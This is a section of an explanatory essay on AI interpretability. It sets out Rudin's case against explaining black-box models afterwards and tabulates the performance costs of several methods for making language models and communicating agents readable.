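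### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. If an explanation matched a model perfectly, it could replace the model. Any simpler explanation must be wrong for some inputs, and users may not know which ones.

Rudin also rejected the assumption that readable models must be less accurate. When the data is a table of meaningful features, such as a defendant's age and number of past offences, a short list of rules often predicts about as well as a complicated model, so using a black box adds risk without much benefit.

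The usual reply is that nobody has shown this for leading language models. Text isn't organized into a few meaningful columns of data, and nobody knows how to write a short list of rules for answering arbitrary questions. Gao and colleagues think it will be infeasible to train a leading model with their method. Steerling-8B is much larger than their models, but it is far less capable than today's leading systems, and most of its computation isn't designed to be readable.

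This is a good reason not to assume that Rudin's point about accuracy extends to large language models, but the point about unfaithful explanations still applies to models of any size. Models designed to be readable need testing too, because a concept's name can be as misleading as an explanation added later.

### What readability has cost so far

The measurements come from different systems and use different units, so they can't be ranked precisely:

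| Method | What became more readable | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining bots kept close to English | Wording | Not measured |
| Image labelling alongside a game | Symbols' match with categories, from 23 to 37 points above chance | None in a very easy game |
| Altered photographs (Dessì and colleagues) | Symbols' match with categories, from 0.50 to 0.58 | About 10 points of accuracy on unaltered photographs |
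| RECAP with 64 chosen words | Whether each word appeared recently | 0.010 nats, too small to distinguish from zero |
| Steerling-8B | Contributions of concepts to each output | Small in smaller models, not isolated at full size |
| Sparse features before each MLP layer | Input to those layers | 8–14 times the training compute |
| Mostly zero weights | Circuits about 16 times smaller | 100–1,000 times the compute for training and use |

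The methods that reduce performance least make only a message or some chosen content readable, and don't restrict the rest of the computation. The two that reduce it most restrict computation throughout the network. RECAP also lost more performance when it had to keep more words readable, so methods that lose little when only some content must be readable may lose more as that requirement grows.
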